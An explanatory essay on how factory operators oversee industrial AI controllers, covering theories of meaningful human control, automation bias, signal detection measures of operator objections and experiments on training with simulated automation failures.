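# Training workers and employers to oversee AI in industry and keep the ability to intervene

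## Industrial AI and the people who watch over it

Industrial AI is software that infers outputs from data and uses them to control, advise on or schedule physical production. It runs in factories, process plants, mines and warehouses, sometimes as a separate program in a control room and sometimes inside a machine. Companies that install it usually keep people in charge. An operator is the worker who runs or watches a machine or process during a shift. The European Union's AI Act uses "operator" differently, for the companies that make, import, sell or use an AI system. The operator's task is oversight, which means monitoring the system while it is in use, judging its behaviour and being able to act on that judgement. An intervention is any human action that stops, overrides, corrects or temporarily takes over what an automated system is doing. In an override, a human decision replaces the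 system's output while work continues.

To intervene successfully, a person on shift needs to notice the fault and have the skill, time, authority and willingness to act. All of these vary with the kind of system and the person's place in the plant.

### Four uses

The OECD's *AI in manufacturing*, which covers the European Union, traces early forms of AI in factories back more than 40 years. Four current uses matter most for oversight.

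In process control, the software recommends or sets values such as pressure, temperature or flow. The OECD's examples are injection pressure in moulding, which affects how many parts a factory rejects, and welding temperature, which affects joint strength. In early 2022, the control-system maker Yokogawa and the Japanese chemical company JSR let a learning algorithm run part of a distillation process for 35 days. The algorithm adjusted valves that operators had previously set by hand.

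Other systems detect people near robots and heavy machinery, and slow or stop the machine when someone comes too close. Amazon's warehouse robot Proteus, introduced in June 2022, carries carts through areas where employees walk and stops when its sensors detect a person in its path. Such a detector is a safety component, a part whose failure endangers people. The OECD lists false alarms, delays in real-time decisions and unpredictable human behaviour among the difficulties with these systems.

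Predictive maintenance uses sensor data to estimate when a part will fail, so technicians can replace it beforehand. In 2023, BMW described such a system at its Regensburg car plant. The software searches data from the assembly conveyors for unusual patterns and alerts the maintenance control centre, which sends a technician to look.

The last use is assigning and scheduling work, which includes deciding which machine does a job, which route a vehicle takes and which task comes next. In mid-2025 Amazon announced DeepFleet, an AI model that coordinates its warehouse robots, and claimed that it would cut their travel time by 10%. A bad schedule seldom looks dangerous on a screen, but it may send a vehicle down a crowded aisle or postpone an urgent repair.

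### How many manufacturers use it

Few manufacturers use AI in production itself. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, found that 10.6% of EU manufacturers with ten or more employees used some form of AI in 2024, up from 7% in 2021. According to the OECD, only 2.8% used it to optimise production processes, which includes predictive maintenance, quality control and autonomous robots. The share was higher in the petroleum industry (10.7%) and in pharmaceuticals (7.6%). These figures are two years old, and the current ones are probably higher, because EU adoption across all sectors rose from 13% in 2024 to 20.0% in 2025, according to data.europa.eu's *Artificial intelligence in Europe*.

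American figures on AI use depend heavily on the wording of the question. The U.S. Census Bureau's fortnightly survey at first asked about AI "in producing goods or services", but since November 2025 it has asked about AI in any business function (*Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*, 2026). In manufacturing, the reported rate rose by 7.5 percentage points, or 159%, between the two versions, according to Allen's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026), a note for the Federal Reserve. That implies a rise from about 5% to about 12%. Factories can hardly have changed that much in so short a time, so most of the increase presumably comes from AI used in office work.

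The software vendor Digit analysed the same survey and put AI use in manufacturing at 13.9% in February 2026. The trade article that reports this figure, *AI Adoption in U.S. Manufacturing Has Quadrupled* (2026), compares answers from before and after the change of wording, so its headline overstates the growth. Adoption across the whole economy has kept rising since then. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, the consultancy's regularly updated copy of the Census data, shows 25.0% of all US businesses using AI by 1 November 2026, though the Bureau had reworded the question again by then.

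Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) found in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, using about 117,000 responses to the Census survey, that production is also among the business functions where American firms are least likely to use AI. Only about one business in ten responded, which leaves room for error. All these percentages are shares of firms, and large firms are more likely to use AI. In the U.S. Census Bureau figures for May 2026, 37% of American businesses with at least 250 employees reported using it, against 19.8% of all businesses. The share of workers whose employer uses AI is therefore larger than the share of firms that use it. None of the surveys measures how many workers have to supervise AI.

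### What changes for the person watching

Factories had automation long before they had machine learning. TechTarget's *Industrial AI agents are not autonomous equipment* describes this older automation as engineered around defined tasks, sensors, controls and repeatable workflows. An engineer writes a rule, such as closing a valve when the level in a tank passes a certain mark, and a small industrial computer called a programmable logic controller carries it out. A technician who doubts the valve's behaviour can open the program and read the rule.

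A learned system gets its behaviour from past data or from trial runs, often in simulation. Nobody wrote down what it should do at every combination of temperature, pressure and flow, so operators learn how it behaves mainly by watching it. What they learn may not help them predict its behaviour in conditions that are new to both them and the model.

Learned systems are also prone to drift, a gradual loss of accuracy as conditions move away from those in the training data. A new supplier's raw material may react faster than the old supplier's, a sensor may age, or dirt may settle on a camera lens. According to the OECD, changing light is a problem for visual inspection, and predictive maintenance models are difficult to transfer from one type of equipment to another. Drift can go unnoticed because the software keeps producing outputs in the usual format and at the usual pace, with no error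 message.

A supplier may also retrain the model and install the new version overnight. The next morning the screen looks the same, but the system responds differently to the same readings. An operator who had learned where the old version tended to go wrong must then learn again, and may not realize this if nobody tells them about the update.

Learned models differ from older automation in degree, not in kind. A conventional controller also performs badly when a sensor fails or the process changes, and engineers alter its program too. But a technician can usually trace its faults to a particular rule or instrument. With a learned model, the cause may lie in the training data, which the plant may never have had.

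### Approving actions and supervising a running system

Two plants can buy the same software and give their operators different jobs. In one, the system proposes a new temperature and the operator must accept it before anything changes. In the other, the system changes the temperature itself and the operator steps in if something looks wrong. National Law Review's *Five Steps Every Manufacturer and Supply Chain Manager Should Take* bases its advice on this distinction. Where people approve each recommendation, it recommends testing before deployment, approval gates and regular checks for drift. Where the AI acts alone, it recommends continuous monitoring, emergency shutdown and a full audit trail.

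The important difference for the operator is what happens when they do nothing. Under approval, the process stays at its old setting, which is often safe, though not when conditions are already changing. Under supervision, every action goes through. However, an operator who has approved several hundred sound recommendations may stop reading them, which is a form of automation bias. Approval also becomes impractical when a system makes adjustments every few seconds.

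In October 2026, Schneider Electric, NVIDIA and Hewlett Packard Enterprise announced AI agents for industrial plants that would "recommend or initiate corrective actions", according to Chemical Processing's *Schneider Electric, NVIDIA and HPE Develop Industrial AI Agents*. The companies said plant personnel would stay in control of critical decisions. TechTarget cautions that industrial agents currently mostly coordinate work around the machines, and that few companies run them in production.

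### Safety equipment

Industrial sites had means of stopping a process long before AI arrived, and most of the terms come from safety engineering.

- An emergency stop is a button or pull-cord with which anyone nearby can halt a machine at once.
- An interlock blocks a dangerous action until a condition holds, as when a press cannot move while its guard door is open.
- An alarm is a signal that a value has left its normal range and that the operator needs to respond.
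- Manual mode is a setting in which the operator, instead of the automatic controller, sets valves, speeds or temperatures.
- An independent safety system has its own sensors, logic and shut-off devices, and it brings the process to a safe state (engineers say that it "trips" the unit) when a value passes a limit, whatever the control system is doing.

Interlocks and independent safety systems work automatically, but an alarm is useful only if someone responds to it, and an emergency stop only if someone presses it.

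### Who is on site

Job titles and powers differ from one site to another, but a typical division of work looks like this.

| Person | Usually sees | Can usually change |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Live readings, alarms and AI outputs for one machine or unit | Settings within set limits; manual mode; emergency stop |
| Maintenance technician | Condition of equipment, sensor faults, maintenance alerts | Parts and sensors; can take equipment out of service |
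| Shift supervisor | Several units, staffing, output against plan | Priorities, staffing, whether a unit slows down or stops |
| Plant manager | Production, cost and incident reports | Budgets, targets, choice of AI system, rules on who may stop work |
| Safety representative | Workers' complaints, incident records, risk assessments | No machine settings; can raise a hazard with management |

One person may fill more than one of these roles, as *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) observes in its account of oversight as monitoring, deciding and intervening. In a small workshop, the operator may also be the maintenance technician. The person who sees a problem first often cannot remove its cause. For example, the operator can switch the AI off for an hour, but the plant manager decides whether to replace it.

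The people in the table may not be able to change the model itself. Most AI in EU manufacturing comes from outside suppliers, and fewer than 2% of manufacturers had developed their own in 2024, according to the OECD. If a model has drifted, the plant may have to wait for an engineer at another company to fix it, and can rely only on its own interventions until then.

### Levels of intervention

Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, ranks interventions by mental effort, which he ties to how much planning they require. He uses "intervention" more narrowly than the definition given earlier, to mean a temporary change after which the automatic system resumes. This excludes the emergency stop, which shuts the process down, and reconfiguration, which changes the system permanently. He argues that people avoid the emergency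 stop because restarting is slow and costly, and so tend to let a doubtful process run. A temporary intervention gives them an option between stopping the process and leaving it alone.

His first four levels are as follows.

1. **Stop and resume.** The user interrupts the system, or rejects one of its outputs, and later lets it carry on.
2. **Take over or modify.** The user controls the process in detail for a while, or alters the system's decision in the current case.
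3. **Change a threshold.** The user temporarily changes a limit, a rule or some data, and the system continues on the new basis.
4. **Explore.** The user makes such a change in order to find out what happens, and adjusts the plan in the light of the result.

Two further levels cover changes whose effects appear only in the future and changes that affect several linked processes.

Herrmann illustrates the scheme with a pump. A predictive-maintenance system detects large pressure fluctuations and issues an alert that the pump needs replacing. The plant operator suspects a false alarm, which is common when such systems are new. She keeps a spare pump ready and ignores the alert to see whether the old pump fails. Rejecting the output is level 1. At level 3, she could raise the amount of fluctuation that the system tolerates before it issues an alert. At level 4, she would look up earlier failures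 that the system had correctly predicted and check whether it would still have warned of them with the higher threshold. Herrmann does not describe a level 2 step for the pump, but keeping the replacement order and moving it to the next planned shutdown would fit.

The experiment is reasonable because the plant has a spare pump and would lose only a little time if the operator were wrong. A similar trial with a reactor's temperature limit could injure people, so the mental effort an intervention takes is a poor measure of its risk.

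Herrmann derived the levels from a psychological theory of how people plan and regulate their actions, but did not test them on users. The ranking of level 2 is the most open to doubt. He rates taking over as only slightly harder than stopping because people can fall back on established routines, but an operator who has hardly run the process by hand for a year may have lost those routines.

### An invented example

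The chemical unit in this example and its numbers are invented. A reactor makes resin by a reaction that gives off heat. An AI controller, trained on three years of the unit's records, sets the feed rate and the temperature once a minute without human approval. The reactor normally runs at about 120 °C, and an alarm sounds in the control room at 130 °C.

One operator watches the unit and two others. Her screen shows the temperature, the feed rate and the controller's target for each. With one button, she can switch the controller to manual and set both targets herself. She can also leave it running and cap the feed rate for the rest of the shift, which in Herrmann's terms is a level 3 intervention.

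A separate safety system measures the temperature with its own sensor. At 140 °C it trips the unit by closing the feed valve and turning the cooling to full. Neither the AI controller nor the operator can change that limit from the control room. Restarting after a trip takes most of a day.

Suppose the plant receives raw material from a new supplier, and the material reacts faster than anything in the controller's training data. The controller keeps the feed rate that would have been right for the old material, and over two hours the temperature slowly rises to 127 °C. The reactor is now 13 degrees below the trip point instead of 20. No alarm has sounded and the safety system has not been triggered, so for the moment the operator is the only safeguard that could respond.

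## What meaningful human control requires, and what training can add

The operator watching the reactor at 127 °C has the means to intervene, but to have control she must also see that the slow rise matters, remember how to run the unit by hand, and believe that her employer would accept some lost output. Meaningful human control means that people can understand and change what a system does, and can fairly be held responsible for it. The term comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, where it won wide support before anyone had a detailed theory of what it required.

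### Three definitions

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to supply a theory of such control. They began with an idea from the philosophy of free will, that people are responsible for an action when it results from a way of deciding that is their own and responds to reasons. They then treated the machine as part of the way people decide, and derived two necessary conditions for meaningful human control, tracking and tracing.

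Tracking means that the system demonstrably responds to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances, and therefore also to the relevant facts. It is tested by asking what the system would do if things were different. For example, an image classifier learned to tell wolves from huskies by looking for snow, because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background. Its answers were right, but it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. The controller in the reactor example has a similar defect, since it did not adjust to the new raw material.

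Tracing means that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands, or is in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may legitimately hold them to account for those effects. That person need not be the operator. A drunk driver may be unable to make decisions at the moment of a crash, but responsibility traces back to the decision to drink. Similarly, responsibility for an accident on the night shift may trace back to an engineer or manager who was not at work at the time.

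The same person must understand an AI system's limits and accept responsibility for its use, which is not guaranteed when a plant buys its models from outside. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but regard its use as the commanders' business, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do. A supplier's engineers and a plant manager could easily end up in the same position. This creates a responsibility gap, in which nobody is responsible for the harm. *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) describes meaningful human control as control that avoids such gaps. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count training and licensing users among the ways to satisfy the tracing condition.

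Safety engineers start from accidents instead of responsibility. Johnsen and Park (2025), in *Meaningful human control in digitalization, automation/AI, and remote oversight*, define meaningful human control as the ability of a system of people, technology and organisation "to be controlled by humans to avoid accidents". The definition covers accidents that affect health, safety, security or the environment, and is "subject to human abilities and limitations". A system that relies on someone to do a job no human could do therefore doesn't meet the definition, even if that person has agreed to be responsible for it.

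Johnsen and Park drew on a literature review, expert interviews and accident cases, mainly from aviation, shipping and the oil and gas industry. They prefer the term "meaningful human control" to the AI Act's "human oversight" because the first covers the design of the whole workplace. The contrast is weaker than they suggest, since they also describe the Act as concerning how companies design systems.

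A third definition concerns the person overseeing the system. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) treat "effective" and "meaningful" oversight as the same thing and consider its main purpose to be reducing risk. They define an overseer as effective if and only if that person meets four conditions.

- **Causal power:** the person can establish a sufficient causal connection to the relevant part of the world, such as the system or its effects.
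- **Epistemic access:** the person has sufficient knowledge of the situation in which they must decide, including the risk and an action that would reduce it.
- **Self-control:** the person can decide for any course of action open to them and, having decided, follow it through.
- **Fitting intentions:** the person has intentions that suit the role, which here means wanting to reduce risks while giving other interests their due.

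A stop button that does not work gives an overseer no causal power, and Sterz and colleagues call such a control a pseudo-option. An overseer lacks self-control if they are too drowsy to concentrate, or if the job is so dull that no normal person could keep their mind on it. The conditions are matters of degree, and how much is enough depends on the setting. The first three together amount to moral responsibility, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible person with fitting intentions. People seem to judge their own responsibility in a similar way. In *Don't blame me* (2026), participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to a drone crash, than participants who had one.

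The definitions can disagree about the same event. Suppose the reactor operator falls asleep and the independent safety system trips the unit at 140 °C. Her oversight was ineffective under the four conditions, but the reactor may still have been under meaningful human control at that moment under the tracking and tracing conditions, because the unit shut down for the reason that mattered and an engineer who understood the hazard had chosen the limit. The four conditions are the most useful of the three accounts for deciding what to teach operators, but they leave out everyone who could have made the operator's job easier.

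### Control and oversight

Oversight, as defined earlier, includes the ability to act. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) distinguish more sharply between control and oversight. They define control as operational measures, taken before or during use, that prevent a failure. Oversight, in their definition, is either review after the event or setting policy. Its purpose is to detect failures, repair them or give people reasons to avoid them next time.

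In the reactor example, the 140 °C limit is control built in beforehand, and the monthly review of the controller's errors is oversight. The operator's job falls between the two. Manheim and Homewood call it active oversight, because she monitors in real time and exercises control when she caps the feed rate. They conclude that any oversight meant to prevent harm needs a means of control. A plant that only reviews its logs may learn a good deal from an accident, but too late to stop it.

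Their example of a production line shows that the boundary is partly a management decision. An automated line makes parts and a human inspector rejects the bad ones. Managers can describe this as an automated process overseen by a person, or as one system that includes the inspector. Under the second description, the company has to judge the line and the inspector together, so it needs to know how many bad parts she misses. It might never collect that figure if it thought of her as a separate check.

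*Keeping an Eye on AI* also distinguishes oversight capability from intervention feasibility. Oversight capability covers the person's authority, skill, willingness and understanding of the situation, and their coordination with others who share the task. Intervention feasibility covers whether an action is available, whether it would address the risk, how much effort and money it would take, how often people would have to do it, and what harm it could cause if it were wrong.

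The reactor operator may be fully capable of running her unit in manual. But if the same raw material reaches the other two units she watches, she would have to set targets for three reactors at once, which might not be feasible. A second operator would solve this problem, but more training would not. Training also can't provide everything capability requires, because capability includes authority, which only an employer or a regulator can grant.

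### The argument for training

Companies that rely on trained operators seldom explain in full why they expect training to secure control. Their reasoning assumes that a trained person will notice the fault, have the skill, time and authority to act, and be willing to use that authority. An intervention succeeds only if all five conditions hold on the same occasion. If each held 90% of the time, independently of the others, all five would hold only about 59% of the time. In practice, the conditions are connected. An operator who notices the problem at 122 °C has more time to act than one who notices it at 127 °C, and one who expects a reprimand may stop looking for reasons to intervene.

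The argument also depends on the intervention working. An operator can meet all five premises and still fail to intervene because the button they press is not connected to anything. Sterz and colleagues cover this under causal power, and *Keeping an Eye on AI* covers it under feasibility, but course designers can easily take it for granted.

| Premise | Role of training | What has to come from elsewhere |
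|---|---|---|
| Notices the fault | Helps | Readings that reveal the fault; a workload that leaves attention for them |
| Has the skill | Can supply it, if practice continues | Paid hours and equipment for practice |
| Has time | Helps slightly | A slower process, earlier alarms, fewer units per person |
| Has authority | Can only explain it | Written rules, access rights, supervisors who respect them |
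| Is willing | Helps | Rewards and penalties that do not punish a reasonable stop |

Skill is the only requirement for meaningful human control that training can meet by itself, and only while practice continues. Noticing faults is harder to teach, though Sterz and colleagues cite research in which people who encountered system errors during training became better at identifying them later. Training cannot help an operator notice a fault that her screen does not show. Later sections cover the evidence on both skill and noticing.

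How much time an operator has to intervene depends mostly on the system's design. If the temperature in the reactor kept rising at its average rate so far, it would reach the 130 °C alarm in about 50 minutes, although a reaction that gives off heat may speed up as it gets hotter. A robot arm may leave the operator a second or two. Training might save some seconds in either case, which would matter a great deal with the robot but hardly at all with the reactor.

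Willingness to intervene depends partly on the person and partly on the job. Training can teach workers that stopping the system is part of their job and does not mean they have failed. Job design may also help. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that motivating and satisfying work could make overseers more likely to have intentions that fit their role, though it notes that designers may be unable to stop people with conflicting interests from doing the job badly.

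Sterz and colleagues take a more generous view of training, saying it can help meet all four of their conditions. They suggest it could even increase causal power, by teaching people manoeuvres they could not otherwise perform. This is compatible with the table, because training can contribute to a condition without being sufficient for it. They based their list on reasoning and earlier literature, and did not measure the size of any contribution.

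Johnsen and Park rank training low for a different reason, which is that it comes fourth of five in the hierarchy of controls, a standard ordering of safety measures by effectiveness. Eliminating the hazard comes first, followed by substituting something safer, engineering controls such as alarms and displays, administrative controls such as training, and finally protective equipment. The ranking is a guide to priorities and does not imply that a particular course is useless. But by this ranking, an employer who proposes to train people to work around a hazard that engineers could remove has to justify that choice.

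### Three difficult cases

An experienced operator at the stop button may have two seconds to react when a robot arm starts to swing towards a colleague. Sterz and colleagues discuss a very similar case. They argue that someone who hits the button by reflex has still made a decision and can count as an effective overseer. In a footnote, they concede that others might call this an instinctive jolt, in which case their definition would need adjusting.

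Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that a reflex, such as pushing a button when a light goes on, does not amount to meaningful control, because the person has too little information or too few options. The robot operator, by contrast, can see the danger for herself and knows that stopping is right. Two seconds may be enough for that, but not for working out why a controller is behaving oddly and choosing among several responses. Johnsen and Park estimate that handling an unexpected situation takes roughly two to ten minutes, so a design that requires a diagnosis in two seconds fails their definition however good the operator is. Responsibility for the outcome would then fall on whoever approved the design.

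An operator in a remote control room can halt a crusher in a mine, but the camera has failed and the screen shows only that the machine is running. She has causal power but no useful epistemic access. By the account of Sterz and colleagues, she is not an effective overseer, and she is not morally responsible for failing to prevent an accident she could not have known about. Training can do little for her beyond teaching her to treat a failed camera as a reason to stop the crusher.

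A colleague at the crusher could tell her by radio when to press the button. That would restore some control, but the colleague would be doing the noticing and judging. Stopping a process without seeing it is also not always safe. Halting the stirrer in a reactor can let heat build up instead of spreading through the mixture, so an operator who can only stop the process, and cannot see it, may make things worse.

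An operator may see the fault, know what to do, and have the time and written permission to stop the line, but the last operator who stopped it lost a bonus. Sterz and colleagues distinguish pseudo-options from options that are real but unattractive, and stopping the line is a real option here. If she lets the process run, she lacks fitting intentions. They note that even having to file a report after each override may discourage people who doubt that they could justify it.

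Under their formula, the operator counts as morally responsible for the harm even though her employer arranged the incentives, because she has causal power, epistemic access and, it seems, self-control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven partly address this problem, because the theory of responsibility they build on treats coercive threats as an excuse. Losing a bonus is probably not coercion, but the threat of dismissal in a town with one employer comes much closer.

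The manager may also be responsible, since Sterz and colleagues allow several people to share responsibility for one risk. The tracking condition does little to help the operator. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system can be under meaningful human control while it serves bad goals. A production line that keeps running because a manager values output above safety may be responding as that manager intends. An employer could therefore have meaningful human control without safety.

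### Green's objection

All of this assumes that human oversight is worth having under the right conditions. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that requiring such oversight can do harm. Of the 41 policy documents he examined from around the world, twenty restricted decisions made solely by machine, fourteen emphasised human discretion, and seven required human involvement to be "meaningful".

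Green found two flaws in policies that require people to oversee agencies' algorithms. First, people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect, since they follow bad advice, reject good advice and often make matters worse when they override the algorithm. Second, the policies make faulty systems look acceptable. An agency can point to the person checking an unreliable algorithm instead of having to defend the algorithm itself, and if the check fails, that person tends to get the blame. Green argues that if an algorithm needs frequent overrides before anyone will trust it, the agency should improve it or stop using it.

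He doubts that training can make human oversight work. Organisations adopt automated systems because the systems outperform people at some task, then ask the same people to check the results, which is often harder than doing the task. He writes that training can reduce automation bias but not eliminate it. He would still accept human oversight if an agency showed in writing that the algorithm is appropriate and that evidence supports the proposed form of oversight, and if the public reviewed and approved the case before the system went into use.

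Green's evidence comes largely from judges, police officers and experiments on prediction. He focuses on human judgment at the moment an algorithm produces a particular decision, which is closer to an operator approving recommendations than to one supervising a running process. A plant can also measure many of its errors directly, as temperature or scrap, whereas a court may never learn whether a detained defendant would have reoffended. The first flaw he identifies may therefore be less severe in industry. The second applies readily, since a risk assessment that lists "operator supervises" as a safeguard can win approval for a controller that nobody has tested on a new raw material.

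Sterz and colleagues reply that the evidence is mixed. They point to studies in which operators did catch automated errors, and to designs that divide the work better between people and machines. In one design, the machine produces a set of possible answers that has a chosen probability of containing the right one. If the set contains only one answer, the machine proceeds with it. Otherwise, a person chooses from the set. Restricting people's choices this way made decisions more accurate for certain tasks. Green himself mentions an evaluation in which child-welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors, and he says that how good oversight can become is an open empirical question. He and Sterz and colleagues disagree largely about what to do until that question is answered.

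Other writers acknowledge the danger and try to make sham oversight easier to expose. *Keeping an Eye on AI*, which cites Green on the illusion of control, calls for methods of measuring whether oversight works. Manheim and Homewood want developers and deployers to argue, for each risk, that their supervision is sufficient, and say that pointing to a human in the loop does not show this. Their demand is close to the first half of Green's remedy. An employer could meet it by introducing faults in a simulator and recording how many its operators catch and correct in time.

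Some designs do not rely on a human to intervene. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a car's fuel injection, which works too fast for anyone to supervise, so engineers program its limits in advance. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest changing the surroundings, for instance by giving automated vehicles their own lanes so that they never meet a cyclist. The warehouse equivalent is a fenced area that robots cannot leave and people cannot enter while the robots are moving.

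Such designs have drawbacks. Programmed limits are sufficient on their own only if engineers have described the system and all the relevant situations, and they can fail when the context changes. Fences take up space and prevent people and robots from working together. The reactor's automatic trip protects against overheating even if no one is awake, but it responds only to temperature. If the new raw material also produced a gas that no instrument on the unit measures, the trip would not respond to it, and the plant would again depend on a person realising that something was wrong.

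## Noticing that the AI is wrong

The reactor operator watches three units, and her only sign that the AI controller has misjudged the new raw material is a slightly high reading of 127 °C on one of them. She can't use her skill or authority to correct the error until she recognises that reading as a sign of a fault.

### Why faults go unnoticed

Serious faults are rare, so most operators have little experience of them. Slides published by the National Academies describe a failure with a frequency of 0.1% across all users that a typical user never encounters. An operator who has watched a controller work well for a year has good reason to expect it to keep working well, and may not know what a failure looks like.

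Monitoring for long periods makes this worse. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* warns that the work can become monotonous, and its workshops suggest that checking everything is a poor remedy. Twelve participants had 20 minutes to oversee an AI that had graded 82 test answers, about 15 seconds per answer. They often tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. An operator who tried to check every setting issued by the reactor's controller would have 480 to check in an eight-hour shift.

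Wrong outputs may also look reasonable. Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) observe in *What is Human in Judgment?* that AI errors are now often plausible but false outputs rather than obvious failures. In the reactor, the temperature rose by 7 degrees in two hours, or about 0.06 degrees a minute. No single setting would have looked odd, and the operator could have noticed the problem only by comparing the current reading with earlier ones from the shift.

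An alarm could make that comparison for her, but people commonly neglect automation because its alarms go off falsely, according to *Humans and Automation*, a 1997 review by Parasuraman and Riley. False alarms often occur because designers ignore how rare the dangerous condition is when they choose the alarm limit. Lowering the reactor's alarm limit from 130 °C to 123 °C would catch the slow rise, but the alarm might also sound several times a shift during ordinary fluctuations. Operators who silence dozens of false alarms are likely to silence a real one too.

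### Automation bias, complacency and justified reliance

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an omission error, the system fails to report a problem and the person does not notice it either. In a commission error, the system recommends something wrong and the person does it. Complacency, or insufficient checking of an automated system, can lead to both. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* reports that it occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. Complacency affects experts as well as beginners.

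Relying on a system is often justified, however. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) describes appropriate reliance as telling correct advice from incorrect advice and acting accordingly. Over-reliance is accepting incorrect advice, and under-reliance is rejecting correct advice. These definitions classify a decision by its outcome, so an operator who checked every relevant reading and still accepted a bad setting would count as over-reliant, though few people would call her complacent.

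To show that people were complacent, researchers need a standard for how much checking the situation required. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) listed the readings a person would need to verify each diagnosis from an automated aid. They then recorded what share of those readings each participant looked at before accepting the diagnosis.

*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that researchers also need to agree on which outputs were wrong. It gives the example of a hiring system that selects 30% of female and 40% of male candidates. Whether an overseer is wrong to accept this result depends on whose standard of fairness applies. Factories can usually determine by measurement whether an output was wrong, but not always. A setting that shortens a pump's life by a month may seem fine to production staff but harmful to maintenance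 staff.

### Hits, false alarms and the threshold for objecting

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies signal detection theory to oversight. The theory separates how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they object. It starts from the hit rate, which is the share of harmful settings the operator objects to, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of sound settings she objects to. The hit rate means little without the false-alarm rate, because someone who objected to everything would have a hit rate of 100%.

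The theory assumes that each setting gives the operator an impression of how wrong it looks. Harmful settings look worse on average, but the two groups overlap. She objects whenever the impression passes some threshold. Her sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the two groups' averages in standard deviations:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.84 and 5% becomes −1.64. The same two values give the threshold, which is usually written c:

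c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

A c of zero is neutral, and a positive c means that the operator is reluctant to object.

Suppose 5 of the reactor controller's next 1,000 settings are harmful. At one setting a minute, 1,000 settings take just over two shifts. The table compares how the operator performs now with how she would perform after each of two imaginary training courses.

| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c | Harmful settings caught | False objections |
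|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80% | 5% | 2.49 | 0.40 | 4 | about 50 |
| After a course that raises suspicion | 90% | 10% | 2.56 | 0.00 | 4.5 | about 100 |
| After a course that improves discrimination | 90% | 2% | 3.34 | 0.39 | 4.5 | about 20 |

Both courses raise the hit rate to 90%, so their results would look the same on a test made up only of faults. But the first course hardly changes d′, the operator's ability to tell harmful settings from sound ones. It teaches her to object more often, and she raises about 100 extra false objections for each additional harmful setting she catches. After the second course, she catches as many harmful settings with fewer than half the false objections she made before any training. Even then, about four in five of her objections are mistaken, because sound settings outnumber harmful ones by 199 to 1.

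Raising suspicion can still be worthwhile if a missed fault does far more harm than a false objection. Suppose that each missed setting trips the reactor and stops production for 20 hours, or 1,200 minutes. The suspicious operator prevents half a trip on average, saving 600 minutes, but makes 50 extra false objections. She still saves production time overall if each one uses up less than about 12 minutes of it. The calculation leaves out injuries, which would justify more suspicion, and the chance that a supervisor who has heard 100 false objections ignores the next one.

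The example treats the 1,000 settings as separate decisions. In a real plant, harmful settings would probably come in runs, as they did when the new raw material arrived, and one objection might deal with a whole run. The operator would have several chances to notice the problem, but she might also get used to the drift.

### Practising with failures

Employers can warn operators that the AI makes mistakes, or let them experience some. Bahner and colleagues compared the two in an experiment with 24 engineering students, one of whom they later excluded for not following instructions. The students supervised a simulated life-support system on a spacecraft, which keeps oxygen, pressure and temperature within limits. An automated aid sounded an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and proposed a repair. The students could check its diagnosis against tank levels, flow rates and graphs,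 but had to click on each reading, which then appeared for ten seconds. They also did two smaller tasks at the same time.

In a four-hour first session, the students all learned to find and repair faults by hand. In the second, they learned to use the aid, and the researchers warned all of them that it could fail. During this training, the aid worked perfectly for half the students but failed to report two of the ten faults for the other half. The experimenter told this second group afterwards how many faults they had detected. All the students then worked for 100 minutes, during which 14 faults occurred. The aid missed the tenth and the thirteenth and misdiagnosed the fourteenth.

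At the first missed alarm, 80% of the students who had only received the warning failed to notice the fault in time, compared with 18.2% of those who had practised with missed alarms. The students who had practised had also looked at more readings while the aid reported no problem, about 19 a minute compared with 14.

By the second missed alarm, the difference had almost disappeared (22.2% against 18.2%), presumably because the students who had only been warned had learned from the first one. Practice with failures therefore helped mainly with the first failure on the job, which in a chemical plant may be enough to injure someone.

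Practising with missed alarms did not reduce commission errors. When the aid gave a false diagnosis, 74% of all students carried out the wrong repair, with almost no difference between the groups. The students who caught the false diagnosis had checked 89% of the relevant readings for earlier faults, compared with 49% for those who followed it. The students seem to have treated the alarm and the diagnosis as separate systems, and to have distrusted only the alarm, which had failed during practice.

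An earlier experiment from the same laboratory, summarised by Bahner and colleagues, tested the opposite case, in which the aid reported every fault during training but sometimes diagnosed it wrongly. Trainees who experienced these errors later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly than those who had only been warned, but they did not check more often while the aid was silent. Bahner and colleagues report a gain in checking, which does not prove that trainees made fewer wrong repairs.

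A later experiment by other researchers compared three kinds of training and left a longer gap before the test. Its 45 participants trained for three and a half hours on a simulated process. For one group the automation was fully reliable, for another it misdiagnosed faults, and for the third it missed them. A week later, all participants worked on the process for three hours and encountered both kinds of failure. Those who had trained with automation that missed faults showed very high automation bias when it gave a wrong diagnosis. Overall, wrong diagnoses caused far more errors than missed faults did. The groups trusted the automation to different degrees after training, but these differences disappeared during the test.

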